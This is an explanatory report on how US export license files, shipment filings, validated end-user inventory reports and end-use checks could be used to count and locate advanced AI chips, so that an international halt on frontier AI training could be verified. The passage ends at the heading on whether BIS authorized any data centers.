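# US export license records and end-use checks as a way to locate the world's advanced AI chips

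## What it means to know where the chips are

The United States has controlled foreign sales of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which sales need a license. To enforce the rules, it collects license applications, shipment filings, exporters' reports, and the findings of US officials who visit foreign buyers. Whether anyone could also use these records to locate the world's AI chips depends a good deal on what counts as knowing where a chip is.

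Interest in locating AI chips comes from proposals for an international halt to frontier training (the training of the most capable AI models). A government that stopped would want proof that the others had stopped too, and it would need to know where their chips are to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore puts finding the hardware before verifying what it is doing. A halt census would be a count of AI chips by location, complete and current enough to verify such a halt.

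### From design to data center

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which an accelerator does with thousands of small arithmetic units working at the same time. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, is the usual reference point, and Google's TPU is another example.

Nvidia's engineers, many of them in California, design the H100's circuit and send the layout as a file to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. It prints the circuit onto silicon wafers and cuts them into pieces called dies. TSMC or a packaging contractor, known as an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) company, then mounts the die next to stacks of fast memory, which come largely from South Korea, and seals the parts into one package. A server builder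 installs the packages, commonly eight to a server, along with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Much of this assembly also happens in Taiwan. The finished server goes to a data center, a building with the power and cooling to run many such machines.

The commercial route is more complicated than the physical one. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe several channels for Nvidia's chips. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or from resellers supplied by distributors. There are only a few large distributors, but there are many resellers, most of them small and scattered around the world. The chip's designer can therefore have perfectly accurate records of its own customers and still not know which building a given chip ended up in.

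The hardware usually doesn't have to enter the United States on this journey. A server assembled in Taiwan for a buyer in Malaysia can fly straight there, even if the payment goes to California, so American customs officers never see the hardware in most foreign sales. Certain chips bound for China are an exception. In January 2026, BIS set out license conditions for them in the Federal Register, and one condition concerns every shipment "prior to export from the United States", so those chips do pass through the country.

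### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods with military uses. They distinguish three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. The Taiwan-to-Malaysia server falls under the EAR because of the foreign direct product rule, even though it was never shipped from the United States.

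This rule places some foreign-made goods under US export law because US technology or tools helped to make them. It applies to an AI chip that meets two conditions. The chip's performance must put it on the control list, and either US technology or software must have gone directly into it or it must have come from a plant whose essential equipment derives from US technology. Advanced foundries depend on American design software and manufacturing equipment, so their chips nearly always meet the second condition. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that when BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to its list of restricted companies, foundries abroad needed a US license to send them the chips they had ordered.

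The version of the rule that applies to AI chips once covered shipments to a limited set of destinations and now covers shipments to any country. BIS kept that worldwide scope when it overhauled the regulations on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes this as a major development in itself.

That overhaul is an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or the "November 2026 rule". It rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had set license requirements for AI chips worldwide and which BIS never enforced. An executive order directs BIS to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence", so an "SI semiconductor" in the new rule is an AI chip.

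A chip can be subject to US law without needing a license, so a count based on license records can miss chips. Under the rules now in force, a seller needs a license to send AI chips to countries on several of the EAR's lists of concern, including Country Group D:5, which covers countries under US arms embargo, including China. The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States if the seller reports the transaction. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. Sales to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country need a license wherever the chips are delivered. But a Japanese firm that buys 10,000 accelerators for its own use in Osaka ordinarily needs no license, so the sale produces no license file,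 however many chips it involves.

Foundries and packaging firms have their own due diligence duties. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry that ships an advanced processor must presume that the processor is a controlled data center chip. The foundry can rebut the presumption with, for instance, a data sheet from a designer that the Bureau has approved or, in some cases, a count showing fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package. The November 2026 rule limited these options for designers in countries that face a license requirement.

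### The control entries and the unit of account

Each controlled product has a code on the US control list. 3A090 covers the chips, and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them. Related paragraphs ending in ".z" cover products that fall under other headings, such as encryption equipment, but contain chips with the same level of performance. The same H100 can therefore appear in one document as a chip and in another as part of a server, and a line reading "100 units" may mean 100 chips or, if the units are eight-chip servers, 800.

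The test for 3A090 is numerical. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can theoretically perform. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Manufacturers' data sheets usually give operations per second, already doubled, so one can multiply the advertised figure by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the threshold for 3A090.a, the upper tier of the entry.

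Less powerful chips can also qualify if their total processing performance (TPP) is at least 1,600 and they have enough TPP per square millimeter of silicon. The main performance tests don't cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, which excludes most gaming hardware.

Nvidia advertises the server version of the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That number assumes sparsity, a trick by which the chip skips over zeros, and BIS counts only performance without it. The usable figure is about 989, and 989 × 16 comes to roughly 15,800 TPP, more than three times the threshold. (The 8-bit calculation gives the same result, since the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.)

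The November 2026 rule centers on a threshold of 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. Sellers now need a license to supply any data center in the world that gives companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than that. At 15,800 TPP per H100, the threshold is about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750, a figure credited to TechCrunch, which corresponds to rounding the H100's TPP up to 16,000. Either count is about 95 servers, a small installation by industry standards. Calculating TPP from the H100's speed with sparsity would wrongly halve the number of chips.

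Analysts measure mixed collections of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total computing power. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, equal to about 2.3 H100s. A hall with 1,000 H100s and 1,000 B200s holds 2,000 chips, or about 3,300 H100-equivalents.

The H100-equivalent is a convenient unit, but it leaves out some differences between chips. The H200 has the same total processing performance as the H100 and considerably more memory, which helps with large models, yet each counts as one. A more serious problem for a census is that an inspector can't tell from "3,300 H100-equivalents" how many chips to look for. Computing power is the right measure of how much training a site could do, but finding out whether any chips are missing still requires counting them.

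### Stock and flow

Trade records measure a flow: so many chips shipped in a given month or year. A census needs a stock, the chips that exist now and the places where they are. To get from one to the other for a single site, one adds up everything that has arrived and subtracts everything that has since left or gone to scrap:

chips on site now = chips received − chips moved elsewhere − chips scrapped

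Export records are mainly evidence about the first term. Suppose a data center receives 6,000 licensed chips over two years, then scraps 300 and sends 1,500 to a sister site in another country under a second license. Adding up the licenses gives 7,500 chips, but only 5,700 remain, 4,200 of them at the original site. If the 1,500 had left without a license, the records would still show 6,000 chips at the original site, with no sign of the discrepancy.

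Avellar and Grunewald consider what records an inspector could check a data center against. License applications and export filings give quantities and end users, but only as cumulative shipments, and the general recordkeeping duties in the EAR do not cover inventory logs. The inspector may therefore know what was shipped to the data center over the years but not what should be there today.

Scher and Thiergart propose that an international agreement establish the stock of chips once, through declarations and physical inspections or by watching the fabrication plants, and then keep the located chips under continuous monitoring. They would mainly track chips rather than search for secret data centers. Hidden data centers may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so a search for a few enormous buildings could miss it. The chip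 supply chain, by contrast, passes through very few companies, which is a good argument for counting chips as they leave the factory. That argument is weaker for chips that left years ago, and existing records are one of the few places to start looking for those.

### Three grades of knowledge

"The government knows where the chips are" can mean different things. A *sale record* shows who bought a chip. An *address record* shows which site a seller sent it to. A *confirmed location* means someone has verified that the chip is there.

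Suppose a builder in Taiwan sells a server to a reseller in Singapore, who sells it on to a data center operator in Malaysia. The builder's invoice is a sale record that names the reseller, so it may be accurate and still give the wrong country for the server. The reseller's shipping papers may provide an address record by naming a building in Malaysia, but that building could be a warehouse, or a headquarters with no servers in it. Avellar and Grunewald point out that documents can also be forged, and they expect paper checks alone to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. To confirm the location, somebody has to go to the building, or use a reliable remote method, and match the serial numbers on the machines against a list.

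Even an on-site inspection can confirm a false location. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the servers were already gone when the conspirators set up non-working dummies for the inspection, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly impersonated an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector who only read the stickers would have recorded a confirmed location for servers that were in another country. Even an accurate check only shows where a chip was that day, since it can be moved afterward.

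None of the three grades identifies who is using the chip. Companies rent computing power over the internet, which regulators call remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer uses chips in another company's data center without taking possession of any hardware. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model on servers known to be in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule is an attempt to control this kind of use. For a halt, location is still more basic than the user's identity, because an inspector who knows which building holds the chips can go there and find out what they are doing.

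The question is what share of the world's AI chips reaches each of these grades, and whether those shares would be enough for a halt census. The shares have to be measured in computing power as well as in number of chips, because a thousand old accelerators have less computing power than a thousand new ones. Calculating them also requires an estimate of the total stock, which has to come from a source other than export records. Six kinds of US record are relevant to how much of that stock reaches each grade. Two of them come from the AI Diffusion Rule and the validated end-user (VEU) authorization for foreign data centers, both of which the November 2026 rule ended.

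| Record | Who produces it | Standing since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export license files | Exporters and BIS | In use |
| Shipment filings | Exporters | In use |
| Data Center VEU reports | Data center operators | Program no longer exists |
| Counts under the AI Diffusion Rule | Exporters and BIS | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Monthly reports under the November 2026 rule | Exporters | New |
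| End-use checks | US officials | In use |

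## What export license files and shipment filings record

A seller applies to BIS for a license before shipping the chips, and BIS keeps the application and its decision to grant or refuse permission in its system. The quantities and addresses in the file are only planned. Evidence that any chips left for those addresses must come from other records, mainly customs filings, which exist only for goods leaving the United States.

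### The application

Sellers apply for a license through SNAP-R, BIS's online portal, on a form that covers both exports and reexports. They name the purchaser, the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that will receive the goods), any intermediary that will handle the goods in transit, and the end user, if different. For each product, they enter the control code, quantity, unit price, total value and a technical description, and state how the end user will use it. BIS estimates in the Federal Register (2026) that the form takes about half an hour.

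A completed form links a number of chips to a named company and address, so it is more useful for a census than an invoice to a reseller, but the applicant supplies every entry. Such entries are rarely public, but on 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of application data on Nvidia and AMD chips for China. The applicants rated the risk of diversion as low in every application, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices. The chairman left open whether BIS had approved sales to them.

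Even accurate entries can be hard to total by company, because some list a subsidiary instead of its parent. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists AMD chips for Orient Power Holdings, a subsidiary of Tencent, and for Beijing Zitiao Network Technology, a subsidiary of ByteDance. An analyst who didn't know that Tencent owns Orient Power Holdings would count only half of Tencent's chips.

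### Review and the licensing figures

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review an application alongside the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and recommend approval, refusal or conditions. If the agencies disagree, interagency committees decide. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. The statutory benchmark is 90 days.

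Those figures cover everything that BIS licenses, including firearms, and the annual report has no separate number for AI chips. Even a separate count of applications wouldn't help much, because one application can cover many chips. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report, says the approved China sales came from 21 applications. They covered 879,868 chips, an average of nearly 42,000 each, but made up less than 0.1% of the applications BIS handles in a year. The House release does give separate figures for AI chips, but only for China and the six months to May 2026.

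Accounts differ on how closely officials reviewed those 21 applications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia's spokesman, quoted by Inquisitr, said the process took more than half a year, and BIS pointed to consultation among several agencies. The dispute matters for a census mostly because the address in the file is only what the seller wrote if nobody checked that the buyer had a working data center.

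### A license is a ceiling

A BIS license normally lasts four years. It permits the sale described in the application, up to the stated number of units, in one shipment or many. The exporter does not have to use the license, and the sale may fall through if the buyer cancels or runs short of money, or if the buyer's government blocks the import. Exporters also have a reason to request more units than they expect to ship, because a second application would take another two months at the 2025 average.

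BIS can attach conditions to a license, such as limits on resale, security measures at the receiving site, or a required report on delivery. The usefulness of a license file depends a good deal on these conditions, because a file with delivery reports shows what was reported delivered as well as what was planned.

The policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted on 15 January 2026 for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips shows how much information BIS can require in a license application. Until then, BIS presumed that it would deny licenses to send such chips to China. Under the rule in the Federal Register, it reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the B200 does not. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule lists no changes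 to this policy.

Applicants under the policy must describe the receiving site's physical security and its procedures for screening customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, applicants must also list any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other countries. They must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers.

The policy also caps volume. The aggregate TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped to US customers, counted from its first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. Every unit of a product has the same TPP, so exports are limited to half the number of chips shipped to US customers. If US customers had received 1,000,000 H200s, Nvidia could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

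The applicant has to state how many units of the model it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States so that BIS can apply the cap. Domestic sales need no export license, so license files ordinarily contain nothing about them. As a useful by-product of the cap, BIS gets a domestic total for each model in an application, though without the buyers' names or addresses.

An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment, though it may test only a representative sample of each batch. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS before the chips leave. The certificate confirms the chips' performance but does not show where they end up.

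### How many H200s have gone to China

Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million advanced AI chips to China and BIS approved about 879,000, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Hindustan Times lists approvals for Nvidia to send 75,000 H200s to Alibaba and 75,000 to Tencent, and for AMD to send 75,000 chips to the ride-hailing company DiDi. These figures look more like limits than orders, since all three buyers are unlikely to have wanted exactly the same number.

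The records, which BIS compiled on 11 May 2026, listed these sales as approved but not shipped. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him as describing exports to mainland China and Hong Kong together as a "very small quantity". This is the latest official statement on deliveries, and it gives no number.

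Nvidia said in November that it had made limited shipments and had since stopped. Inquisitr also reports, secondhand, that Nvidia took in $2.4 billion in one quarter from sales of H200s and related products in China. If all of that came from H200s at $30,000 each, it would amount to about 80,000 chips, or 9 percent of the number BIS approved. Both assumptions are guesses, so the estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. It doesn't necessarily contradict Kessler, since the chips could have shipped after he spoke.

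Export approvals are easily mistaken for deliveries. Inquisitr paraphrases Chris McGuire, a former US official, as saying that companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies received over 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China. His figure is evidently a share of approvals, since the four listed companies that the committee highlighted (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD) were approved for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the 879,868 approved in total. The approvals don't show what share of the delivered chips went to listed companies.

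### Shipment filings

When goods leave the United States, the exporter or its agent files Electronic Export Information (EEI) through a government database called the Automated Export System (AES). The filing lists the exporter, the ultimate consignee, the destination country, the date and port of export, the carrier, a commodity code, the quantity and the value. For licensed goods it also includes the license number, so an official can collect all the filings under one license and see how much of the license the exporter has used.

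Licensed exports need an Electronic Export Information (EEI) filing regardless of value. Most unlicensed exports also need one if the goods under a commodity code are worth more than $2,500, although shipments to Canada are generally exempt. A single H100 costs many times that, so shipping one to Osaka without a license still normally creates an EEI record.

Exporters write their own shipment filings, just as applicants write their own license applications, and some exporters lie. The Bureau of Industry and Security's list of 2025 convictions includes a man who submitted false export documents to help smuggle stolen vehicles. He got six months of home confinement and a $4,000 fine. A penalty that small would do little to deter chip smuggling, since one eight-chip server can cost more than a house.

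A shipment from one foreign country to another produces no EEI, because the filing requirement applies to goods leaving the United States. A server flown from Taiwan to Malaysia therefore needs no filing, even if US law required a license for the sale. In that case, BIS has a record of what it authorized but gets no routine notice that anything has shipped, unless a license condition required delivery reports. The seller must keep its invoices and shipping papers for five years, but has to provide them only if BIS demands them.

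The importing country may not be able to fill the gap either. In December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips and told parliament that his government didn't know who they were, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

The H200 sales to China are an exception. The January 2026 policy applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS still applies a presumption of denial to reexports of the same chips to China. Practically every lawful H200 in China should therefore have an EEI record with a date and a license number. The government should be able to count these chips exactly, so Kessler's choice to say "minimal" doesn't reflect a limit of the data.

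### Which sales needed a license, and when

The absence of a license file is informative only if the sale required a license when it took place. Whether it did depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer's ownership, and the rules have changed several times. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes the first controls, which date from October 2022 and concerned China. In October 2023 BIS extended them to more countries and to Chinese-owned firms abroad.

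Nvidia designed the H20 for China with less computing power to stay within US export limits. The Commerce Department later required a specific license for it anyway, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. H20s that Nvidia sold before that requirement have no license files, but later ones should.

| Date | Sales affected | Treatment from that date | Source |
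|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Advanced AI chips to China | License required | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| October 2023, in force 17 November | More destinations, including most of the Middle East; companies anywhere with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | License required | National Law Review; Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| By May 2025 | Nvidia's H20 to China | License required | Capacity Media |
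| January 2026 | H200-class chips from the United States to China or Macau | License still required; case-by-case review, 50 percent volume cap, testing in the United States | Federal Register |
| July 2026 | United Arab Emirates | Controls loosened; current rules require a license but except preapproved entities | AsiaOne; Holland & Knight |
| 19 November 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | License required, except for US-headquartered companies if the seller reports the sale | Bureau of Industry and Security |
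| 19 November 2026 | Data centers anywhere that give companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | License required | Bureau of Industry and Security |

The table omits the AI Diffusion Rule because BIS never enforced it.

A Malaysian-owned company needed no license to buy 5,000 H100s for its own use in Kuala Lumpur in October 2026, but it needs one for the same purchase in January 2027. WilmerHale notes that shipments already on their way on 19 November could finish under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

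The new control on data centers may also create license files for chips that are already installed. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an operator that already provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. Its application would cover hardware that may have arrived years earlier without a license. Operators that serve only recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, are exempt.

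### The year of confusion over Chinese subsidiaries

From May 2025 to May 2026, some sellers may have shipped chips without legally required licenses because part of a license requirement had been moved within the regulations. An analysis in the National Law Review explains that the 2023 rule, which took effect that November, required a license for sales to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country, wherever the buyer was located. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement into a different section as part of its worldwide scheme. BIS then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements. This left it unclear whether BIS would still enforce the older requirement, which was now among them.

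BIS answered on 31 May 2026 with guidance confirming that a sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, for example, had needed a license all along. Genuine data center operators that were already using such chips could keep using them until further notice. BIS also pointed sellers to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations.

FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from a Washington think tank, instead dates the requirement to the AI Diffusion Rule and says it lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing that rule. The earlier date is better supported. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, an analysis of the May 2025 announcement, listed sales to companies with a Chinese parent among the older controls that BIS had announced no plans to change. So at least some export lawyers read the law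 correctly at the time, and a careful seller could have done the same.

Nobody has published a count of the chips sold this way. FDD points out that orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are located, surged during the period. The surge is suggestive, but other buyers were also building data centers there.

A census is more likely to miss chips sold without a required license than chips that need no license. Someone who knows that Japanese buyers need no license will look for their chips in other records, but may take the lack of a license file for a Chinese subsidiary, which does need one, as evidence that it has no chips. Servers shipped from the United States should at least have an EEI filing, probably with an entry stating that no license was required, while those shipped straight from Taiwan to Singapore have neither a license file nor an EEI filing. Voluntary disclosures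 could reveal some of these sales, but only from sellers willing to admit to a violation.

### One license from grant to expiry

An invented case shows how much the records can differ from what is at the site. In March 2027 BIS licenses the sale of 10,000 H100s, in 1,250 eight-chip servers, to a data center operator in Malaysia. Three lots of 300, 275 and 200 servers ship from the United States, with 6,200 chips in total. The operator later moves 125 servers, with 1,000 chips, to a second building it owns across town. The table counts each lot as arriving in the month it ships.

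| Date | Event | Chips in the license file | Chips in EEI filings so far | Chips at the licensed address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | BIS grants the license | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| May 2027 | First lot, 2,400 chips | 10,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| September 2027 | Second lot, 2,200 chips | 10,000 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| January 2028 | Third lot, 1,600 chips | 10,000 | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| June 2028 | Operator moves 1,000 chips | 10,000 | 6,200 | 5,200 |
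| March 2031 | License expires with 3,800 chips unshipped | 10,000 | 6,200 | 5,200 |

The license file overstates the number of chips at the address throughout, and by the end it gives almost twice the true number. The filings are much more accurate, and exactly right until June 2028, provided the reader converts servers to chips. The exporter shipped servers, so the quantities on the filings may be 300, 275 and 200. If the same servers had come from Taiwan, the filings column would be zero in every row, and BIS would have only the license's figure of 10,000 unless it had made delivery reports a condition.

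The operator can lawfully move the 1,000 chips in June 2028 without a new license, unless a condition of the existing license ties the servers to the first building. The chips stay in Malaysia with the same owner and the same use, so under the EAR no transfer has taken place. Sending them to another country would have been a reexport, which might have required a license and so created a new file.

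## Inventory reports under the data center validated end-user program

In the invented Malaysian case, BIS never learns that the operator moved 1,000 chips across town, because nobody has to report it. From October 2024 to November 2026, US regulations contained the Data Center Validated End-User (VEU) program, which addressed this problem for some foreign data centers. BIS could approve a data center in advance, and exporters could then supply it with AI chips without a license for each sale. In exchange, the operator had to report its inventory twice a year, keep the chips at approved sites and admit US officials.

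### Who could apply, and what they had to disclose

The validated end-user (VEU) program predates the controls on AI chips. The oldest entries on BIS's list date from 2007 and allow approved companies in China to receive specified goods, mostly for making chips, without individual licenses. BIS extended the program to data centers on 2 October 2024, with a rule in the Federal Register (2024), and renamed the original version the General VEU.

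A data center was eligible if exporting AI chips to its country required a license and the country was not in Group D:5. In 2024, eligible countries included most of the Middle East, but not China, which is in D:5, or Japan and Malaysia, where buyers generally needed no license. Even if every eligible data center had joined, the reports would have covered no chips in the United States, China or most allied countries.

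Operators could apply themselves, or an exporter or reexporter could apply for them. A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments decided on the applications. The data center's host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be used safely and securely. BIS expected ten applications.

Applicants had to provide the address of every place where the operator would use the chips, identify the chips by control code, and explain why the data center needed them. The required information did not include the number of chips, although one of the security plans had to describe how much computing power each use required. Applicants also had to disclose business ties to military organizations and to companies on US restricted lists, and to name current and potential customers unless the law prevented it.

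The security questions were the most detailed. For each location, applicants described physical protection, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and network access controls. They also explained how they would log activity, check the identity of cloud customers, report incidents and keep Chinese-made equipment out of the building. An inspector with this file would have known a good deal about a site before visiting it, including which logs to ask for.

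BIS changed these questions in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule split the authorization into a universal and a national version. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, a copy of the requirements as of June 2026, shows that only applicants for the national version still had to list customers. They also had to explain how they could verify that the chips had not left the country. BIS gave the example of timing a signal's round trip between a chip and a nearby secure server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a short delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

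### Approval in place of licenses

If the committee approved an application, BIS sent a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions. Exporters could use the authorization only for companies listed publicly in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748 of the regulations. The list gives each company's sites and the control codes of the goods it may receive. Before the first shipment, an exporter had to obtain the operator's signed certification that the operator would comply with the program. The exporter also had to notify the operator in writing of what it was shipping under the authorization.

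This arrangement made chips harder to count because the public list gives no quantities, whereas a license for 10,000 chips at least sets a maximum. Unless the approval letter set a limit, the government would have had no chip count for an authorized data center until the operator and its suppliers sent in their reports.

### The operator's report

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, as in force in November 2024, required the operator to provide four kinds of information.

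The first was "a record of current inventory of eligible items received". This would have shown BIS what a data center held, without BIS having to work it out from shipments. But "eligible items" meant any controlled goods that a data center needed and that required a license, which could include networking equipment as well as AI chips. The text did not specify whether to count chips or servers. It was also unclear whether the inventory had to include chips received earlier under an ordinary license.

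The operator also had to state when it received the items and who took delivery, which would have let BIS match the inventory against suppliers' records.

Third, the operator had to describe how it was using its computing power. A halt would ultimately require knowing not only where the chips are but also whether anyone is using them to train a frontier model. But the regulation set no format or level of detail, so "cloud services for business customers" might have been enough.

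Finally, the operator had to list its current customers and describe what each used the computing power for. A Chinese developer renting servers in the Middle East should have appeared by name on that list, unless it rented through an intermediary.

None of the four items mentions a location. An operator with one authorized data center would in effect have reported the inventory at a known address, but an operator with three could apparently have submitted a single total. BIS could have required locations in the approval letters, where it planned to specify the contents of the reports. It was also working on further rules and guidance when the program opened, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*.

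### The suppliers' reports

Companies that shipped chips to an authorized data center from another foreign country had to send BIS their own reports every six months. Each report had to give the data center's name and address, the destination, and the quantity, value and control codes of the goods. The preamble to the October 2024 rule also includes any intermediate consignees among the required details, but the binding text does not.

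These reports covered shipments that EEI filings do not, such as a server flown from Taiwan to Saudi Arabia. Sellers shipping from the United States did not have to file these reports, presumably because their EEI filings already contained most of the same information.

| Record | Written by | What the quantity means | How often | Covers shipments between foreign countries | Shows chips leaving later |
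|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License file | Seller | Most the seller may ship | Once, before the sale | Yes, as planned | No |
| EEI filing | Exporter or its agent | Items that left the United States | Each shipment | No | No |
| Reexporter's VEU report | Reexporter | Items sent to the data center | Twice a year | Yes | No |
| Operator's VEU report | Data center | Items on hand | Twice a year | Yes | Yes, at the next report |

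Of the records in the table, only the operator's report would have kept an address record up to date. BIS could demand the same information as a condition of an individual license, but no other general US rule is known to have required it. A possible exception is the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which gave that country its own terms in July 2026 and may require reports from data centers.

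### Moving chips and admitting inspectors

An authorized operator could use the chips only at its own approved facilities. It could move them within the country only to another site that BIS had authorized for the same operator, and it needed separate permission to send them abroad. The General VEU, by contrast, allowed transfers within a country.

If these limits had applied to the operator in the Malaysian case, BIS would have had to authorize its second building also before the operator could move 125 servers there. Under the Data Center VEU, unlike under the ordinary rules, such a move evidently counted as a transfer, because the program's text covers moves between two sites of "the same VEU".

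Every applicant also had to submit a signed statement agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials. The committee could ask for a visit before approving the data center, and after approval BIS could inspect the records behind the reports, including at the site. The regulation provides for periodic reviews but doesn't set their frequency or how much of the inventory officials should check. It also doesn't expressly give officials a right to count chips, but reviewing an inventory record would be hard without comparing it with the machines.

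### How BIS could have tested a report

The operator wrote its own report, so the figures were reliable only if it was honest and kept good records. BIS could have checked them against the suppliers' figures. Suppose an operator in Saudi Arabia reported 5,000 chips at the end of December and 8,000 at the end of June. If reexporters reported sending it 2,600 chips in those six months and EEI filings showed another 900, it should have had 8,500. BIS could have asked the operator about the missing 500, which might have been scrapped, still in transit or sent to China.

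The comparison would not catch an operator who sold 500 chips and still reported 8,500, because the figures in all the paperwork would match. Detecting the sale would require a visit. Serial numbers would have made that visit easier, but neither the operator's report nor the reexporter's had to include them. With only a total, an inspector has to count every chip in the data center and can't tell whether the operator has borrowed servers for the inspection.

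Even a plain list of serial numbers would have let inspectors check a random sample. If 60 of 1,000 listed servers were missing, an inspector who looked for 50 chosen at random would have about a 96 percent chance of discovering that at least one was missing. BIS could have required such a list in the approval letter.

Timing was another weakness. Operators had until 15 July to report on the first half of the year and until 15 January to report on the second. On 14 July, the latest report BIS held would normally have described the inventory on 31 December, more than six months earlier. An operator could have sent chips away in July and brought them back before 31 December without a false entry in either report. Operators also had to report "material or substantive" changes to their authorization promptly, but one that shipped chips secretly was unlikely to report it.

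If BIS stopped requiring a license for a type of chip in a given country, the conditions attached to those chips also lapsed. BIS could still review records of the earlier shipments, but over time those would have become a less reliable guide to where the chips were.

### Whether BIS authorized any data centers

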